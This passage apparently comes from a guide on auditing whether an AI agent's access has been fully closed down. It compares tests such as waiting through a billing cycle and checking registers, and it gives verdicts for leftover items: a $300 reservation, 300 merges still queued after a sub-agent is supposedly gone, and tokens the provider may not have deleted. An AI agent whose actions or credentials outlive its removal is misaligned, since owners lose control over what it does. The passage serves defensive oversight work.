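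| Wait through one billing cycle | Only the expected charges | Free accounts, annual subscriptions, and keys that cost nothing to keep |
| Compare the register with services' lists | Every item matches | Services nobody knows about, the provider's own machines, and the supplier's trust in the mailbox |

The credential test would miss the $300 reservation, and the schedule test might miss it too. The billing test would find it only after the firm had been charged. If the records service lists its customers' reservations, the comparison is the only one of the four tests that could find it in time. That is a good reason to do the comparison on day 14 rather than last.

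The firm can then use Zhu and Wang's verdicts without their software. On day 15 the verdict for the whole task is "not closed", because 300 merges are still queued, even though the sub-agent that would have carried them out is supposedly gone. If staff empty the queue on day 21 but the firm still has only the provider's word that it deleted the sub-agent's tokens, the verdict becomes "cannot tell".

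By day 60 the office manager may be able to report on each system separately. If every test has gone well, the owner could accept "closed, as far as we could test" for the records system, the cloud account, the card and the mailbox, and "cannot tell" for the provider's machines. This is more useful than a single "closed" because the owner will know which company to ask if something unexpected happens on day 90.
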